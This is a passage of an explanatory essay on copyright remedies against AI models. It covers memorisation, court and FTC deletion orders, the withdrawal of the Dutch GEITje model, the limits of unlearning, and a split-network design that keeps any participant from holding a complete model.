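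No one appears to have published such a test of Covenant-72B. Its training data was mostly filtered web text rather than a library of books, so it may have memorised fewer novels than the Llama models did. But Llama 1 65B, which was trained on only slightly more text, had memorised a substantial part of Harry Potter. Willems is therefore right that proof is often difficult, though it would be wrong to conclude that it is generally impossible. Proof is easiest for famous books in large models with published weights.

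If a court treats a model as a copy of the books it has memorised, a developer that publishes the weights has distributed copies of those books, while a company that keeps its weights private has not. Cooper and colleagues see no good reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly. But they doubt that all open models deserve protection, because developers can reduce memorisation, for example by removing duplicate books from the training data.

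### What a court can order

Even a claimant who wins may get only some of the following remedies.

| Remedy | What the defendant or host has to do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Pay the claimant | The data, the model and all copies |
| Injunction | Stop training, hosting or offering the model | Copies held by people outside the order |
| Deletion of data | Erase its copies of the dataset | The weights already trained on it |
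| Destruction of the model | Erase its copies of the weights | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Removal from hosts | Take down the download page | Other sites, torrents and private copies |

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. EU law also provides for recalling and destroying infringing goods, if this is proportionate. A court could apply these rules to a model that it considered an infringing copy.

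Destroying a large model over one book would be drastic, since an average book in Books3 is about one eight-millionth the size of Covenant-72B's training text. Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that deletion would be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI. A licence fee or a filter on the model's answers might protect the newspaper with much less harm to people who use the model for other things. The argument for deletion is stronger if a developer built the model largely on pirated works, or if the model would reproduce them on request.

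### Models deleted after action by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has made companies delete models. Those cases concerned deception and privacy, so a publisher can't use the same powers to enforce a copyright, but the cases show what deletion involves.

The first order came in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data about Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Cambridge Analytica had to delete any algorithms that originated even partly from that data. It had filed for bankruptcy the year before, so it no longer had a business that depended on them.

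The Everalbum case is closer to the copyright dispute. The company ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software. The FTC alleged that it had misled customers about this and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions it had made of users' faces, and the models it had built with users' pictures. Mintz reports that it had 90 days to delete the models.

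The order had little effect on the company, which had already replaced the models it had to delete. The company told Biometric Update, a trade publication, that it had released a new model in September 2020 that used no Ever users' data. By the time of the settlement, it had also closed the app and renamed itself Paravision.

By 2023 the FTC had used this remedy in five cases, according to CyberScoop. It had also proposed that Amazon's security-camera company, Ring, delete algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Some lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, a term borrowed from orders to surrender illegal profits. The name misleadingly suggests that deletion is a way to recover past profits, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that one of the FTC's main powers does not let it demand. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Wilf-Townsend argues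 that the FTC may still be able to order deletion because it changes what a company does in future.

The current FTC seems less keen to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Law360 reports that the settlement did not require anyone to delete data. Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had not shared the data with third parties. But the deletion came 12 years after the transfer, and it is not publicly known whether other models derived from Clarifai's survive elsewhere.

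A deletion order works best when one company has the only copies. Even then, the regulator usually has to trust the company's statement that it has deleted everything.

### GEITje

GEITje, a Dutch language model, shows what can happen once a model's weights are public. Edwin Rijgersberg, a machine-learning engineer, released it in December 2023 as a hobby project. He made it by further training Mistral 7B, a model published by the French company Mistral, on 10 billion tokens of Dutch text. One of his two sources was the Dutch Gigacorpus.

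BREIN, the anti-piracy group behind the *Ziggo* case, had the Gigacorpus taken offline in the summer of 2024. It then objected to the model, GEITje, saying the training data included tens of thousands of Dutch books from the shadow library Library Genesis, as well as articles copied from news sites. Rijgersberg replied that the law allows text and data mining for science and that scientists used GEITje. BREIN answered that anyone could download the model for commercial use, and that the exception requires lawful access to the works. BREIN attributed this requirement to the AI Act, but it comes from the 2019 copyright directive.

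No court ruled on the dispute. Rijgersberg said he couldn't afford a long legal fight, and in early 2025 he deleted the weights. His notice on the *GEITje-7B-chat* page on Hugging Face says he did so at BREIN's "pressing request". A week later, the creator of another Dutch model based on Mistral 7B withdrew it too. That developer had not specified which books were in the training data, but BREIN thought so much Dutch text could hardly be free of copyrighted works. It asked for the sources and any licences, and said it would otherwise sue.

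BREIN got the makers of both models to remove them from their pages without having to show that either model could reproduce a sentence of its training data. The threat of legal costs was enough to persuade a hobbyist whose name was known. The same letter would be less effective against a pseudonymous group or a company that could afford to defend itself.

Copies of GEITje remained online after its withdrawal. In May 2026 the hosting service Featherless AI's *GEITje-7B* (2023) still listed the original model. In July 2026 TensorBlock's *GEITje-7B-chat-v2-GGUF* still offered a chat version in 12 compressed forms, of between 2.7 and 7.7 gigabytes, on Hugging Face, the same site from which Rijgersberg had deleted his own copies. BREIN could probably have had these public copies removed with another complaint, so their survival shows how much follow-up a withdrawal needs. Private copies would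 be harder to remove, because BREIN has no list of who has them.

The withdrawal may still have achieved much of what BREIN wanted. TensorBlock's page showed only six downloads in the previous month, and a company that wanted a Dutch model would have little reason to choose one with a known legal problem. But anyone who still had the Dutch text could repeat the training cheaply, because Mistral 7B was still available:

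6 × 7 × 10⁹ weights × 10 × 10⁹ tokens = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

One Covenant-72B peer could do that in about 27 hours.

### Why unlearning can't reach old copies

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer contains, or no longer uses, something it learned. The most reliable method is to remove the text from the dataset and train again. For Covenant-72B, that would mean repeating about 80 days of work by 20 powerful peers. The organisers could save time by restarting from a copy of the weights saved before the model was trained on the text, if they had kept one. A design such as FlexOlmo avoids this retraining when only one expert has learned the text.

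The methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights until the model stops reproducing the text. They are harder to verify, because the model may have learned to avoid one form of a passage while still retaining the information needed to produce it. More training or a different prompt can sometimes bring the passage back. An adjustment broad enough to remove every trace might also damage the model's knowledge of the same subject or style.

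Each of these methods produces a new set of weights and leaves the old one unchanged. Unlearning can therefore stop a company's own service from reproducing a book, but it can't alter or recall copies of the model on other people's computers. The developer can publish the corrected version and ask people to switch. Hosts could recognise the old file by its hash, as they can with a withdrawn dataset, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its hash, so each of TensorBlock's 12 versions of GEITje would need its own entry on a blocklist.

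### A model that no participant holds in full

Pluralis Research has since worked out a version of the split model in Long's "No-Off Problem", in which there is no complete copy to recall. The company's motive is financial, rather than to escape legal control. If every contributor could copy the finished model, nobody would have to pay the network for access, and the network couldn't reward the people who trained it.

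*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a model split by layers into stages, with each peer holding one. Someone could still collect all the weights by leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every stage. The network therefore keeps changing the stages so that those saved at different times don't fit together.

A simple example uses one number for each stage. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. The network picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages are now 12 and 2.5, and their product is still 30. Next it picks 3, which gives 36 and about 0.83, again with a product of 30. Someone who saved the first stage after the first change (12) and the second stage after the second change (0.83) gets 10,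 which is useless. The real method does the same with large tables of numbers:

first stage's output weights → output weights × T

second stage's input weights → T⁻¹ × input weights

T is a random transformation and T⁻¹ reverses it. The two peers discard T after each change.

Long and colleagues also estimate the risk that an attacker collects a complete model. Suppose a network has ten stages with two copies of each, and the attacker controls 1% of the machines. Without the changes, the attacker could expect to see every stage within about 50 reassignments. With the changes, the estimated chance of getting a matching set in that time is about 3 in 100 billion.

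10,000 changes had almost no effect on the quality of predictions in models with 500 million and 1 billion weights. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed running a model by 3% and training by 1.6%. An attacker could try to train mismatched stages to work together again, but this took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch. These models were much smaller than Covenant-72B. The protection also depends on most participants being honest and no group controlling a large share of the machines.

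A court could order an identified peer to delete its stage, but not the whole model, because the peer doesn't have it. A claimant might also struggle to show that a few layers contain a copy of a novel, because those layers can't produce text by themselves. Testing the whole model would be harder than testing Covenant-72B, because claimants would have to access it through the network, just as they have to access a commercial model through the company that runs it. The design does allow the training data to be public, in which case the claimant could search it.

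The design also has a weakness that would help a court, because the model stops working if all copies of any one stage disappear. Adding copies makes this less likely but gives an attacker more chances to collect a matching set, so protection against attackers depends on keeping the number of copies low. A court would still find it hard to remove a stage, because the network doesn't reveal which stage a peer holds, and a spare machine could take over a stage while another copy was still online. Stopping many peers at once would be more effective than pursuing them one by one.

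The people who offer the model to customers are easier to stop. Pluralis's plan depends on selling access, so someone has to advertise it, take payments and connect users to the network. A court could order an identifiable company to stop doing this in the court's country, and app stores, payment firms and business customers might then withdraw. The peers might keep the model running without the company, but they would lose much of the income meant to keep them in the network.

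A published model is harder to recall than this, even if one company trained it in one data centre. According to Cooper and colleagues, people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025, and they conservatively guess that it has been downloaded a million times since its release. A court could order Meta to delete its own copy and stop distributing the model, but every complete copy elsewhere would still work. The same is true of Covenant-72B, because its organisers published the weights. A model on a split network, by contrast, would be lost if enough peers left, unless someone had saved a matching set of stages.
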